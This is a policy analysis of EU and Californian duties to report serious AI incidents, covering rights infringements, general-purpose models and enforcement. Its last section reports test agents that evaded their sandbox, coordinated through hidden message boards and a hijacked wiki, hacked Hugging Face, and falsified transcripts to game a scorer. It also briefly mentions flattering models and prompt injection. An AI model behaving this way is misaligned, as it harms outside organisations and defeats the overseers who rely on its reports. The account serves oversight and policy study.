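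A provider that is short of time can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authority before altering the system in any way that could obscure the cause. The Commission's examples of such changes include software updates, changes to log files and overwriting training data. Retraining the model is the obvious way to fix a biased hiring tool, but it could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong, so the provider would need to inform the authority first.

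The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority can order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority must also notify the Commission of every serious incident, even if it has taken no action. This goes well beyond SB 53, which does not require the developer to investigate or correct anything after reporting.

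The fines depend on who supervises the system. National authorities fine most companies under Article 99. Article 99(4) lists certain breaches and sets one of the Act's scales of fines for them. The AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, can fine a company for breaking any provision that applies to it, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". This wording implies that the list is incomplete, so national authorities may need to use their own countries' penalty rules for some duties. The AI Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day that it fails to answer questions or correct a fault when ordered to. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine an EU institution up to €750,000 for breaking the reporting rules.

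### What counts as a rights infringement

The rights clause has no counterpart in the American state laws and is the hardest of the four to apply. The Commission ties "fundamental rights" to the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, which protects privacy, personal data and equal treatment, among other things. The clause covers infringements of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect these rights, not harm to a right as such. The clearest examples of such obligations are in the EU's directives against discrimination and its data-protection regulation, the GDPR. If a hiring tool marks applicants down for having a foreign name, somebody has probably broken an obligation of this kind. Marking them down for using an unusual font is also unfair, but it probably doesn't break one.

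The party that breaks the law is often the deployer. For example, discrimination law prohibits an employer from discriminating, but the employer may have bought its hiring software from a provider that has no contact with applicants. The provider then has to report that its own customer may have broken the law. A provider that wants to keep the customer has a reason to conclude that nothing reportable occurred.

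It is also unclear whether discrimination by design counts as an "incident". The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned departure from a system's normal performance. A strict reading would leave out a lending model that performs exactly as its designers intended but uses postcodes in a way that excludes minority neighbourhoods. The Commission evidently does not want this result, because it lists such a model among its examples of reportable incidents. It could make the final guidance clearer by stating that a system can cause an incident while working as designed.

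#### The limit of scale

The word "serious" appears in the clauses on health, infrastructure, property and the environment, but not in the one on rights. Under the ordinary reading of a legal text, that omission is deliberate, so a single unlawful rejection by a high-risk hiring system would be reportable.

The Commission reads the clause much more narrowly and says that only infringements that "significantly interfere" with Charter rights "on a large scale" should be reportable. It gives three examples: a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods or with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. It points out that the duty concerns *serious* incidents, and it worries that authorities would otherwise receive a flow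 of reports that need no action. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident supports the Commission on severity, since it covers only "serious" violations of human rights.

It does not support the Commission's requirement of scale. An infringement can be grave even if it affects only one person. A system that helps assess asylum claims might wrongly mark one applicant's evidence as unreliable, and officials might then send them back to a dangerous country. Under the draft, this would not be reportable as a rights infringement because it affects one person, although the applicant's death would be reportable if the system had indirectly caused it. The Commission's concern about the number of reports is reasonable, but requiring either severity or scale would have addressed much of it.

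The scale test also makes some of the Commission's own examples puzzling. The Commission illustrates indirect causation with one person's wrongly refused loan, but a single refusal would not meet its scale requirement and so would not be reportable. The example apparently shows only how a causal link works.

Guidance does not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice could still read the clause literally. Until then, a provider that follows the draft has a decent defence if it does not report a small case. The draft is less helpful for medium-sized cases because the Commission does not say how many people count as "large scale", whereas the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance count affected clients. A number would suit discrimination poorly, though, because an employer that rejects every disabled applicant may have had only six.

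#### Who decides

The duty in Article 73 can apply before a court or regulator has found an infringement, so in practice the provider is the first to judge whether one has occurred. An authority can then examine the report, an equality body or data-protection authority can form its own view, and a court may eventually rule. Because discrimination cases can take years, almost every report will rest on the provider's provisional opinion about another party's legal obligations.

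That opinion may be hard to form even when the facts are clear. EU law allows an employer to use a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantages a group if the criterion is a proportionate means of pursuing a legitimate aim. A requirement to lift heavy boxes may exclude more women than men and still be lawful for a warehouse job. The software provider knows that the criterion has this effect, but only the employer can say whether the criterion is necessary for the job.

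The Act also leaves a small gap over when a provider must report a rights infringement. A provider can report when it is merely likely that its system caused the harm, but this allowance does not cover doubt about whether the result was an infringement. The Commission's draft guidance does not explain when a provider becomes "aware" of one. It could be when a statistician finds a disparity between groups, when a lawyer says that the disparity is probably unlawful, or when a court agrees. A cautious provider would send an incomplete report at the second point and complete it later, but a less cautious one could say that it was still unaware. The final guidance could close the gap by treating a reasonable belief as awareness, as New York does for critical safety incidents.

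One objection to leaving the first decision to the provider is that companies will judge in their own favour. In a November 2026 open letter, a coalition of civil-society groups made a similar complaint about the EU's rules for frontier models (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They wrote that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and they asked the EU to build the capacity to check. Article 73 likewise relies on what providers declare. It also does not assure providers that authorities will not use their reports against them, which would matter a good deal to a company deciding whether to report a doubtful case.

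Authorities do not have to rely on the provider alone. Deployers must tell them about serious incidents they identify, and people can lodge complaints. An authority investigating a high-risk system can demand the provider's documentation, its training and testing data, and, if other methods have failed, the source code. These powers make concealment risky once an authority has a reason to investigate, but they are much less effective when nobody has complained, which is often the case with discrimination by software.

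### How a provider could find out

Someone rejected by an algorithm usually sees only their own rejection and gets no explanation. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. A single employer may not notice a problem either. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 20 of 100 men and 14 of 100 women at one company. If the tool treated the two groups alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. But if 50 companies use the tool with the same results, it has shortlisted 1,000 of 5,000 men and 700 of 5,000 women, a gap too large to plausibly attribute to chance.

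In this invented example, each employer could truthfully say that it had found nothing, and only the provider could combine the 50 sets of results. This is a good reason to place the duty on the provider. The Commission's requirement of scale also directs the duty at patterns of this kind, which partly answers the objection that reporting duties miss discrimination because it is visible only in aggregate.

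But a provider needs data to identify incidents. Article 72 requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform after sale, throughout the systems' lifetime. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. Employers may be reluctant to share hiring records, and the duty does not cover sensitive operational data from police forces. A provider whose customers run the software on their own computers could have very little data on how it performs.

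To detect discrimination, a company also needs to know who belongs to which group. EU data-protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity, health or religion, so the company may have avoided collecting it. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, extended this permission to deployers and to other kinds of AI system, where strictly necessary and under the same safeguards. This should make patterns easier to find, but the amendment does not itself oblige companies to look for bias.

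Certain deployers will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system and send the results to the authority. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for these assessments, which become compulsory on 2 December 2027. An assessment could record which groups are at risk, so that the provider and the authority can compare later results with it, but because it is made before use, it cannot show that anybody has suffered discrimination.

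A provider could probably do all this within 15 days if it already records outcomes by group and an employer sends it a well-founded complaint. It would compare the complaint with its records, ask a lawyer whether the gap looks unlawful and send at least an incomplete report. If it has to start collecting the data, 15 days is far too short. However, the period starts only when the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that never checks may never face a deadline. It might then be in breach of its monitoring duty, but an authority would have to discover that separately.

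Even if every provider is diligent, harm spread across several companies' systems can go unreported. Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 and the EU Act and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, according to Schwab and colleagues. Under Article 73, a provider can combine results from its own customers, but not with a rival's results. If five companies sell hiring tools trained on similar data, and each tool slightly disadvantages the same group, none of the five may have a large-scale infringement to report. An authority could see the common pattern only if the providers had reported the small cases, which the Commission's draft does not require.

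### Who receives a rights report

Which market surveillance authority receives a report depends on the AI system. For AI in products such as lifts, it will usually be the existing product regulator. For AI in the eight listed areas, the recipient varies. The financial supervisor receives reports about a bank's credit scoring. For AI that police, border or asylum authorities use, and for AI in the courts, member states must choose their data-protection authority or a body with similar independence.

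Many of these authorities know little about discrimination, so under Article 73 an authority that receives a rights report must inform the national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data-protection authorities. Member states were due to publish lists of these bodies by November 2024. For systems in the eight areas, the bodies can obtain documents about the system through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for them if necessary. If the documents do not show whether an infringement occurred, a rights body can ask the authority to arrange technical tests of the system. For example, an equality body that suspects a hiring tool of preferring male names could ask the authority to submit identical CVs under male and female names.

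This power to request tests is probably the most useful part of the arrangement. A rejected applicant can seldom prove how the software reached its decision, and an equality body may have no engineers. The equality body and the market surveillance authority could together obtain evidence that neither would have had alone. The public will see little of this evidence, because the authorities must protect trade secrets and investigations, and Article 73 has no equivalent of California's annual summary.

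Under the 2026 amendment, a provider reports to the AI Office instead if the same company or corporate group makes both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The same applies to AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include systems in critical infrastructure and the financial systems of banks. The AI Office will therefore receive most reports about, for example, a recruitment assistant that an AI company builds on its own model, which should help the office notice a fault that appears in several countries.

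The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred. If an AI assistant from a company with its representative in Ireland discriminates against applicants in Portugal, the information goes to the Irish authority under the amended text. The rule on informing rights bodies also applies to the AI Office, with "the necessary changes", but the text does not specify whether the Portuguese equality body should be informed.

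### Why banks and device makers report only rights infringements

Some providers already have to report failures under other EU laws. To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73 of the AI Act requires some providers to report only rights infringements. This limit applies if the system is in one of the eight listed areas and its provider is subject to equivalent reporting rules, or if the system is a medical device or a safety component of one.

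The rights clause remains because the other laws rarely require companies to report rights infringements. Financial companies must report major computer failures and may also report significant cyber threats. If a lending model rejects applicants from minority neighbourhoods but runs without interruption, it has not failed in that sense, and the financial regulator would not learn of the problem through these reports. The European Commission gives another example, in which an insurance tool infers people's genetic predispositions from their pharmacy purchases and raises their premiums without their consent.

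Software that misreads scans is one of the Commission's examples of indirect harm, but it will usually be a medical device, so an injury it causes would be reported to the regulator under the rules on devices rather than Article 73. Article 73 would cover the same software if, for example, it infringed patients' right to equal treatment by being much less accurate for those with dark skin.

The draft is less convincing on finance and infrastructure. The statute limits what a provider must report only if the *provider* is subject to equivalent rules. A bank that builds its own credit model is subject to such rules, but a software company that sells credit models to banks may not be, in which case it must report all four kinds of harm. The Commission obscures this distinction by referring to AI systems that "are considered financial entities", although an AI system cannot be a financial entity.

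For infrastructure, the Commission treats the reporting duties in two EU laws on the resilience and cybersecurity of essential services as equivalent to those in the AI Act. It concludes that incidents involving AI in water, energy or road traffic would be reportable under the AI Act only for rights infringements, as when software that rations electricity during a shortage repeatedly cuts off poorer districts. Yet elsewhere in the draft, it says that a serious outage reported under the cybersecurity law should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible. It is hard to see how both can be right. If the exemption is as broad as the Commission suggests, few infrastructure incidents would remain subject to the AI Act's two-day reporting deadline.

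Other products are outside Article 73 altogether, including cars, aircraft and ships, because the EU regards their own safety rules as sufficient. The 2026 amendment also excluded machinery. The draft guidance still lists machinery as subject to Article 73, so the Commission will have to correct it.

The reporting duty may also not cover companies that build AI for their own use. Article 73 applies to systems "placed on the Union market", which the Act defines as supplying them to others. Elsewhere, the Act often adds "or put into service", which includes systems for a company's own use. Read literally, Article 73 would require a company that sold recruitment software to report discrimination caused by it, but not a large employer that wrote the same software for itself. Lawmakers may not have intended this, and the Commission does not discuss it in the draft.

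### Where the duty stands in December 2026

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date and published a draft, with a draft reporting form, on 26 September. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November, especially examples of overlap with other reporting rules. The draft had blanks where the Commission meant to add an example for medical devices and further cases in which a deployer cannot reach a provider. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, expected a final version to apply from August 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the "large scale" requirement is still only a proposal.

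The delay has done little harm so far because the main duty has also been postponed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Parliament and the Council said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

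The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, Article 73 seems to cover no systems. The deployer's duty to pass on incidents is also postponed. A provider that discovers today that its recruitment tool rejects women does not have to report it under Article 73, though the employer may still be liable under discrimination law.

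When the duty starts in December 2027, it will cover only some of the high-risk systems in use. The Act generally covers systems already on the market before then only if their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and keeps the same basic design could stay outside the reporting duty indefinitely. Providers update software often, so many tools will probably come under the Act in time, but they will have a reason to describe their updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

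The amendment also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI in a product that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance. AI that shortens waiting times for a lift, for instance, would not be high-risk unless its failure would endanger people. This will reduce the number of product incidents that companies have to report from 2028, but it will have little effect on reporting for AI used in hiring, credit or policing.

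Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone the burden without reducing it. The postponement still matters to people whom a biased system rejects in 2027, before the reporting duty begins. Until then, authorities will also have no Article 73 reports from which to judge how often providers detect infringements or whether "large scale" is a workable test.

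## The EU duty to report serious incidents from the most capable general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, legally termed general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, they must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about these incidents and possible corrective measures. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. Article 73 seems to cover no systems until December 2027, so of the two duties, only the one in Article 55 applies for now.

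Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident, with its four kinds of harm. Article 55 applies that definition to much the same companies as SB 53 covers. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a model falls under Article 55 if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it has no revenue test. Almost any model large enough for SB 53 and on sale in the EU will therefore come under Article 55. The article also covers risks short of catastrophe. The definition of systemic risk reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale, as well as harm to public health and safety.

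Article 55 is therefore the closest existing example of a single definition that requires frontier developers to report both catastrophes and breaches of rights. However, it doesn't cover a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone, because this causes none of the EU's four harms. Such deception may be reportable in California under SB 53.

### The Code of Practice and its deadlines

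Article 55 does not say when a delay becomes "undue" or what a report must contain. Those details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Working groups chaired by outside experts drafted the Code, which is voluntary. Providers may rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence that they do.

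The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers incidents. Meta has not signed. It has the same legal duty as the others and may show compliance in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but it has not promised to meet the Code's deadlines. If Meta took three weeks to report a death, the AI Office would have to argue that this was undue delay, presumably by citing the Code's ten-day deadline as the normal standard.

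| Result of the model's involvement | First report under the Code | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only if it meets one of the four clauses, for instance because loss of control injured someone |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury |
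| Death | 10 days | Only by a listed route, such as loss of control |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | Only by a listed route |
| Fundamental-rights infringement | 15 days | No |

A provider must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, whereas under Article 73 a deployer's knowledge can start it. For example, if a newspaper reveals that a recruitment service has been rejecting older applicants, the company whose model the service uses has no deadline until it learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

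The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 73 and is much broader than California's clause on weights. Under the Code's glossary, it covers any case in which an unauthorised person, or the model itself, accesses or transfers model weights held in secure storage. The AI Office should therefore learn of a theft within five days, while Cal OES might learn of it only after an injury, if at all.

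The legal basis for requiring reports of cybersecurity breaches is weak. A breach is not one of the four harms in the Act, and the Code's glossary states that the Act's definitions prevail over its own. A company could argue that a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody is not a serious incident, so the deadline never applies. Calling the theft harm to property does not help much, because the company still has its own copy of the weights and can go on using it. On the other hand, the Code lists breaches separately from harm to property, which would be pointless if every breach had to qualify under another heading. Signatories probably understood the commitment this way when they made it, but it is less certain that the AI Office could fine one of them for not reporting a theft.

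### What a report contains

The first report has to cover seven matters:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm, and the victim or affected group;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved;
- the available material on the model's part in the incident;
- what the provider has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

If the provider doesn't yet know something, it says so in the report. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By the final report, it must have added an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns it found while monitoring the model. It keeps the records for at least five years.

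This is far more than California requires. Cal OES does not have to ask who was harmed or why. The item on the affected group is especially useful for protecting rights, because a report of discrimination would be of little use without it. But the final report has no fixed date. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures, so a company that is slow to correct a fault can keep sending monthly updates instead.

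The root-cause analysis may be the hardest part to do well. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) noted that the Code's third draft called for such an analysis without explaining how to conduct it or what information to use. The final version is somewhat more specific, requiring the provider to describe the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. Ezell and colleagues would also want records of what an agent did, details of the tools it used and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts).

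One of their examples shows why even a developer with full access may struggle to identify a cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial had caused the problem. In other cases, the evidence is spread across companies. If hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into sending a user's private data to a stranger, the causes include the page and the agent's failure to filter what it reads, and the developer may have a record of only one.

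The Code's drafters also said that providers must keep records in advance because information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered, and a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of the harm.

The Commission published a reporting form based on the Code on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It told companies that the form would make reporting more consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal, suggests improving the form with a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

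Signatories also "recognise" in the Code that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which notification does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts remain about whether the principle will hold in practice. The statement gives companies much weaker protection than NASA's aviation system gives pilots. It does not prevent the AI Office from opening an investigation because of a report, and an injured person could still sue. It is probably most useful to a company's lawyers, who can let a report go out before they have decided who was at fault. The AI Office must treat the reports as confidential, and the Code does not require anyone to publish them.

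### Near misses

Signatories do not have to report a near miss as an incident, but they have to take near misses into account at four points:

- when they compile the list of risks that a model might pose;
- when a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, which requires them to reassess their safety framework;
- when a near miss materially undermines their published or unpublished case for a model's safety, which requires them to update the model's safety report;
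- when they report a serious incident and have found a connected pattern, which can include data on near misses.

The second and third points give the AI Office an indirect way to learn of near misses. A signatory must give the office access to an updated framework or model report within five business days of approving it, and explain what changed and why. Suppose an agent finds a way to shut down a hospital's network during a test, and an engineer stops it in time. The company does not have to file an incident report. But if it had justified releasing the model partly by claiming that the model could not do this, it must revise the justification, and the revised report should mention the test. A near miss involving another company's similar model can also require an update.

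Relying on this update is slower and less certain than a direct duty to report. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for the update, and the company judges whether its earlier reasoning still holds. The update requirement also applies mainly to systemic risks, so if a model nearly caused a large privacy breach, that would not lead to an update unless privacy was among the risks the company had assessed.

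### A definition written for systems

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an "AI system", but Article 55 regulates models. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other software, such as a chat window or the tools that let an agent browse the web. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* calls this a contradiction and attributes it to the late addition of general-purpose models to a law designed around systems. It also notes that lawmakers defined a serious incident as harm that has already occurred, although the rest of the Act is mostly about the risk of future harm.

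The Code avoids this difficulty by referring to incidents in which a provider's model was involved. For most events, the distinction between a model and a system makes no practical difference, because a model can rarely do anything until it runs inside a system. A chatbot that encourages a user to harm himself and an agent that deletes a power company's files are both systems. Stolen weights are harder to classify, because no AI system malfunctions when a thief copies them from storage. The wording therefore gives a company a second argument against reporting the theft.

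A court would probably not apply the literal reading strictly. If incidents involving systems fell outside model providers' duty, Article 55(1)(c) would require almost nothing, and judges usually avoid interpretations that empty a provision of meaning. But the Commission has not clarified the point, and its draft guidance on Article 73 expressly leaves aside the duty on general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company has never released. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that it may, while *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026) finds a gap in the phrase "placing on the market".

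### How far the duty covers rights

A signatory that learns of a rights infringement involving its model has 15 days to report it. Whether it learns of one depends largely on what it monitors, and the rest of the Code directs it to focus on other risks.

Every signatory must assess four "specified" systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The first three closely resemble the pathways in SB 53. Manipulation is closer to a rights concern, since the Code's description mentions exploiting people based on protected characteristics, but it concerns campaigns aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.

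Discrimination and privacy appear in a longer list of examples that companies must draw on when they look for further risks. The company then decides which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Bias in ranking job applicants would probably fail the first test, because much weaker software is biased too. Californian legislators seem to have left rights out of SB 53 for a similar reason. A model's ability to work out someone's medical condition from scattered online posts would be harder to exclude, since it may well improve as models become more capable.

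If a company decides that a rights risk is not systemic, its monitoring does not have to look for that kind of harm. It would still have to report an infringement it learned of in another way, because neither the Act nor the Code's section on incidents limits the duty to systemic risks. The Code is voluntary and cannot narrow the statute, so a company could not avoid reporting by citing the Code's rule that all its commitments serve the assessment and reduction of systemic risk. Still, companies have much less reason to look for rights infringements than for signs of a cyberattack.

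The law is also not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes. The Commission has proposed a "large scale" test for rights infringements in its guidance on high-risk systems, but it has published no equivalent for models. The test may well apply to models too, since it would be odd to read the same definition in two ways. Without such a limit, a popular chatbot could produce many reportable infringements a day, for example by inventing criminal convictions for real people in breach of data-protection law. The Code partly eases this burden by letting a company combine similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period.

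Article 55 also lacks Article 73's requirement that the authority receiving a rights report inform the bodies that enforce fundamental rights. The "national competent authorities" mentioned in Article 55 are mainly the bodies that supervise AI products, so an equality body could be unaware of a discriminatory model that the AI Office knew about.

### Harm in a customer's product

Model providers can observe their own products fairly well, and signatories that run a chatbot or agent on their own model must monitor the model there. But thousands of other businesses may use the same model, and the provider sees much less of what happens in their products. For example, if a letting agency uses the model to write assessments of prospective tenants, the provider might be able to see the inputs and outputs, unless it has promised not to look. It would not see which applicants got a flat or which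 ethnic groups they belonged to. If the agency had downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own computers, the provider would see nothing.

The Code deals with this mostly by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also help users and businesses report incidents by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". This obligation is modest because it does not require the letting agency to tell the model provider anything. Article 73 will not fill this gap, because it does not require a business that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model to inform the model's maker.

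Experience in other industries suggests that reports from several kinds of people would help. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of them reached the American aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had filed. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be similarly spread along the supply chain. But AI incidents can be harder to notice than bird strikes, which pilots usually detect. A rejected tenant, for example, may not know that a model was involved.

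The AI Office now has its own complaint tool, whistleblower tool and reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The letting agency, a tenants' group or an employee of the model provider could therefore alert the office to a harm that the provider had missed or kept to itself.

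### Enforcement since August 2026

The reporting duty applied for a year before the AI Office could penalise anyone for ignoring it. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

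The AI Office's power to demand evidence may matter as much as the fines. If a provider reports that a fault in one customer's software caused an incident, the Office can ask for the records and try to reproduce the failure on the model. SB 53's section on incidents gives Cal OES no comparable power.

The Commission still prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and describes the new powers as a fallback, but it has started to use them. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, Mätzler reports. Huxiu puts the number of recipients at more than 30. By mid-October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

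The AI Office may not have enough people to examine many reports closely. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for active enforcement, argued that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research group Pour Demain considers the planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The workload will grow in December 2027, when the office starts receiving Article 73 reports about high-risk systems that companies have built on their own models.

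## The 2026 OpenAI agent incidents tested against each definition

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody was hurt. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, while California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. The EU's definition of an incident is broader than California's, but its clause on fundamental rights seems to have contributed little to the different outcomes.

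### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the problems began in May, while the company was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many training runs, the agents were not supposed to use the internet or contact one another. They found ways to do both, leaving messages in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The first security alarm in July came after the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service on 4 July, but the leaders who handled it did not know how significant the team's earlier observations were. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests.

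One of the tests measured how well models can hack. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to find out what the models could do. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

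By 8 July, the agents had a new message board. On 10 July, they found working Hugging Face login details exposed online, and over the next two days they used these and some previously unknown software flaws to get into the company's systems. They ran code on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests only on 20 July, a day after an alert about strange activity on OpenAI's network. Agents had meanwhile gained administrator access to a research cluster on that network. OpenAI told Hugging Face and went public on 21 July.

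OpenAI then gave three outside investigators access: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of them ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

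The agents' written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could get it to pass them on impossible tasks. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts for cheating. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting answers they had worked out days earlier.

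OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and most of the intrusion into its own network. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material and could not rule out that it had misled them. The public therefore knows a good deal about what the agents did but much less about what OpenAI knew and when, which a regulator would probably ask about first.

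### The German wiki and RubyGems

Two other incidents became public in September, both after outside researchers had found them. OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, and left about 18,000 messages there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The agents used the dormant site for two months to pass messages to one another, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September and called it misalignment, meaning the models had behaved in ways nobody intended. Reuters had found that the company's leadership knew about it weeks earlier.

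The other incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. According to Euractiv, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit a flaw.

OpenAI was not alone. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

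### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He was clearly right on three of the four clauses.

| SB 53 clause | What fits the break-in | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Any sign that they took or changed weights, and any death or injury |
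| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
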